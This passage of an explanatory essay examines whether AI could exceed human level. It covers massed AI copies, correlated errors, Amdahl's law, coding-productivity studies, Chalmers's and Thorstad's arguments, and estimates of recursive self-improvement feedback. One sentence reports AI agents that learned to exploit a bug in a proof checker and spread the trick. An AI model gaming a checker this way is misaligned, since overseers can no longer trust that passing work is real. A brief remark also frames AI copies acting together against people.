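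Shared learning is further off. In principle, copies can combine the changes that each one's experience would make to the network, so a thousand copies could learn from a thousand days of work in one day. But developers mostly freeze a model's network before they release it, which is one reason GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. Genewein and colleagues warn that studying a record of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. They also concede that biological brains may use less energy, because analogue computation could be more efficient.

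The number of copies could become very large. By their estimate, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending on it by 2.5, and the efficiency of AI programs by 3. Together these multiply to about 11, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would be a factor of 10 billion, so for every copy that developers can run today they could run more copies than there are people. Investment can't grow like this forever. But even if it stopped growing, they estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task would fall by a factor of four a year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. (More advanced systems may need much more computing power each, which would leave room for fewer of them.)

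### Would a million human-level AIs be superhuman?

Genewein and colleagues argue that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, partly on the basis of these numbers. Even if every individual system stalled at about the level of a median person, perhaps because of the abstraction barrier, developers could still run millions of them at high speed and organise them into companies or research institutes. People already organise in this way to do things that no individual could, such as building an airliner.

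The argument holds for work that can be divided among many workers, such as checking a million medical images, but it doesn't establish how much other work can be divided this way. Genewein and colleagues raise this question and leave open whether groups of AI systems could handle most research and development or only a fairly narrow set of tasks.

It also matters what we compare the group with. An AI exactly as good as a competent engineer, running ten times as fast in 10,000 copies, could do as much work in a year as 100,000 engineers. That would make it vastly superhuman compared with one engineer, but only equal to an industry that employs 100,000 of them. Comparing it with one person is odd anyway, because so much of what people can do depends on tools, books and other people. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had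 to farm or hunt for his food.

For an employer, the fairest comparison is probably between the AI and the staff that the same money would buy. Someone worried about a conflict between AI and people should compare all the copies that could act together with all the people and tools that could oppose them. Genewein and colleagues chose large groups of experts as their standard for superintelligence to avoid having to decide where one AI ends and the next begins. They also considered a stricter standard, under which an AI is superintelligent only if adding a large group of people no longer improves the result. An AI with a single serious weakness that people could make up for would fail that test, however many copies were running.

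Even if individual AI systems plateaued at human level, AI as a whole would not be limited to what one person can do. Whether AI would surpass human organisations depends on how well copies of a system work together.

### Why a copy can be worth less than a colleague

A good team contains people who notice different things. A thousand copies of one AI, given the same question and the same information, tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* advisers each estimate a quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is *r*. Averaging their estimates is then as good as averaging those of

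*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent advisers. If *r* is 0.25, ten advisers are worth about three independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under four. A million are still worth fewer than four. Nobody should take 0.25 as a measurement for AI systems, but any correlation above zero sets a limit of 1/*r*.

Shared errors do less harm when one success is enough and a computer can recognise it. GPT-6 Astra solved three more of the Erdős problems when Epoch AI gave it extra attempts, and the wrong attempts cost only money. They do more harm when an opponent is looking for weaknesses, since anyone who learns the ring trap can use it against every copy of KataGo. (Developers who find a repair can also install it in every copy overnight, which no army or hospital can do with its staff.)

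Developers might be able to make copies of one AI system diverse by giving them different instructions, documents or roles. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far this would produce the benefits of a varied human team. They think groups of AI agents currently gain mostly from working in parallel rather than from specialising.

Large groups also have to coordinate. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and a thousand can form 499,500, so large organisations use layers of managers to limit who has to talk to whom, but information gets lost as it passes up through the layers. AI systems could communicate much faster, and an AI chief executive might in effect talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers. But faster communication also spreads errors faster, as it did among the agents that learned to exploit a bug in a proof checker.

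### Steps that nobody can hurry

An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a person doesn't finish every project a hundred times sooner. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which 90 go on analysis and 10 on waiting for cells to grow. Doing the analysis 100 times faster cuts it to 0.9 weeks, but the cells still take 10, so the project takes 10.9 weeks and runs about 9 times faster. In general,

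overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*),

where *p* is the share of the work that speeds up and *s* is how many times faster it gets. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Speed of the fast part | If it is 90% of the work | If it is 99% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 91 times |
| Unlimited | 10 times | 100 times |

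If 10% of the work stays at its old pace, doing the rest 1,000 times faster instead of 100 times faster saves little additional time. Skipping most of the waiting would save much more. Quality can help here where extra speed can't, because a cleverer system might choose experiments so well that it needed fewer of them.

Even in software development, which involves no cells or chemicals, AI tools have increased coding activity much more than releases, the finished versions that developers make available to users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with coding agents that work interactively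 and 180% with autonomous agents. Releases rose by only 30%.

The gain shrank at each stage from writing code to releasing it. According to Quartz (2026), developers with interactive tools wrote 741% more lines of code, but submitted only 65% more code for review and produced only 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate rise in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no rise in total use. The study was not a randomised trial, and releases vary in size, so the figures are only a rough measure of useful output. But Chen and Stratton found a similar pattern inside companies, where human review delayed the work.

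Demirer and colleagues describe software as a chain with human weak links. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. We can see how poor by putting this figure into a standard formula from economics and assuming, for illustration, that AI and people start out contributing equally:

output = (½ *A*⁻³ + ½ *H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

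where *A* is AI effort, *H* is human effort and both start at 1. Doubling AI effort raises output by 21%. Unlimited AI effort raises it by just 26% as long as human effort stays the same.

The estimate describes how people and AI worked together when the data were collected, and it would stop applying if AI could also do the reviewing, testing and deciding. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can clear such bottlenecks as long as the process doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. That is a large exception, and unwritten knowledge was one of the things that slowed the experienced programmers in METR's first trial. But the minimum reading of "human-level" would require an AI to acquire that knowledge as well as a new employee does. An AI that could do this would remove the human bottlenecks, but the work would still have to wait for experiments, customers or courts.

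### Chalmers's argument from extendible methods

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) that human-level AI would probably lead to AI above human level for a simpler reason. It goes roughly like this:

1. If people build human-level AI, they will probably use an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.
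2. They will be able to extend the method soon afterwards.
3. Extending it will produce an AI more intelligent than any human.

Ordinary reproduction creates human-level minds, but parents can't extend the method to produce cleverer children. Copying a particular brain into a computer might not be extendible either, if nobody understood how the copy worked. Machine learning looks much more extendible, because developers can enlarge a network, train it for longer or give it better data, and they have been improving models in these ways for years.

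An extendible method can still have a limit, and the argument would fail if that limit were at human level. That would be a remarkable coincidence unless something tied the method to people. Learning from human text could do so, but AlphaZero and the recent results in mathematics suggest that developers can get past that limit where a computer can check the answers. Step 3 is less secure for abilities such as judging which research questions are worth asking, though even there a modest improvement would be enough to pass the best human.

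Goertzel credits Chalmers with answering another objection, that "intelligence" is too vague a term to carry the argument. The argument still works if intelligence is a jumble of abilities, as long as technology can keep improving some of the important ones. But this weakens the conclusion, because if only some abilities keep improving, the result is an uneven system rather than one that is better than people at everything.

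Chalmers then argued that this could start an intelligence explosion, because an AI more intelligent than its designers should be better at designing AI. For the process to go far, each gain in intelligence has to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, the fiftieth is more than 100 times as capable as the first. If the first gain is 10% but each later gain is half the one before, capability never rises more than about 21% above the first AI's. Capability keeps increasing in both cases, so the fact that AI can improve itself isn't enough to show whether its capability will explode or level off.

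### Will ideas run out faster than researchers multiply?

In 1996 Yudkowsky put the case for an explosion in terms of computer speed, in an essay that Goertzel quotes. Speeds double every two years. If AI researchers as good as people are doing the work, they think twice as fast after the first doubling, so the next one takes a year, then six months, then three. The steps add up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite. (Yudkowsky's estimate for the date was 2021, and he has since disowned parts of the essay.)

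A small change to either of two assumptions would keep speed from ever becoming infinite. If 10% of the original two-year cycle is factory work that nobody can speed up, each doubling takes at least about ten weeks, though progress would still be very fast. If each doubling needs twice as much thinking as the last, every doubling takes two years, even though the researchers keep getting faster.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes arguments of this kind in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and that physical resources run out. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example at chess. He therefore thinks that predictions of sustained explosive growth need unusually strong evidence.

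Computer chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up the usual rate of improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that 18 times as many *artificial* researchers would be easy to get. A developer could move computers over from other work within hours, or wait a little over a year for computing power and efficiency to grow by that much. This is a good answer if progress is limited by the number of researchers, but not if each new idea also needs a bigger experiment. By one estimate, 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 was for experiments rather than final training runs, and extra researchers would have to share the same computers.

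Thorstad's points are strong evidence against an intelligence explosion, but they give little support to the claim that human level is a ceiling. Chess programs improved only steadily while computers improved exponentially, yet the programs still became far better than every human player.

### Measuring the feedback

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out how strong the feedback is now. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The condition is

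*r* × *c* × *e* > 1.

- *r* is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Each has roughly tripled every year, so *r* is about 1.
- *c* is how much capability responds to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It rises by about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7.
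- *e* is the proportional increase in research effort that one extra point brings.

The product exceeds 1 only if *e* is more than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its Opus 4.7, so the company would have crossed the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research more than about 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' speed. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, then 0.3%, and so on. The feedback dies away after bringing the total improvement to a little over 2%.

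This estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to people's work, not to research as a whole. If staff make up a third of the inputs, as one estimate of training costs suggests, the 9% gain per point falls to about 3%. But 9% is an average, and the recent rate could be higher. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the rate would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the feedback is getting stronger and don't rule out that it will soon sustain itself.

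AI developers' own measurements also show increases. Anthropic reported that the code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a test of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than Anthropic's human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. None of these figures measures how much faster the companies are producing better AI. Lines of code are an especially poor guide, because little of the increase in Demirer and colleagues' data reached users, and the share of computing power going to AI coding could have started from almost nothing. No company has published the most useful figure, which would be how much research improves with each new model.

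The pace of AI self-improvement depends on the delay in the feedback as well as its strength. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research it leads to, along with the rising difficulty of further gains. If a company takes a year to train, test and deploy a model, even strong feedback will act slowly.

The acceleration might also be temporary. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further improvements to that process can save at most another $500,000. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind because AI will probably be better at some parts of AI research than at others.

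For the same reason, AI could improve faster at the skills that AI research needs and at little else. The feedback depends on programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check easily, not on comforting patients or running schools. Cunningham and colleagues think faster progress in these narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than faster progress across the board, though a narrow system might discover a way of learning that improved everything else. Until that happened, self-improvement would widen AI's lead over people where it is already strong and barely change its weakest abilities.
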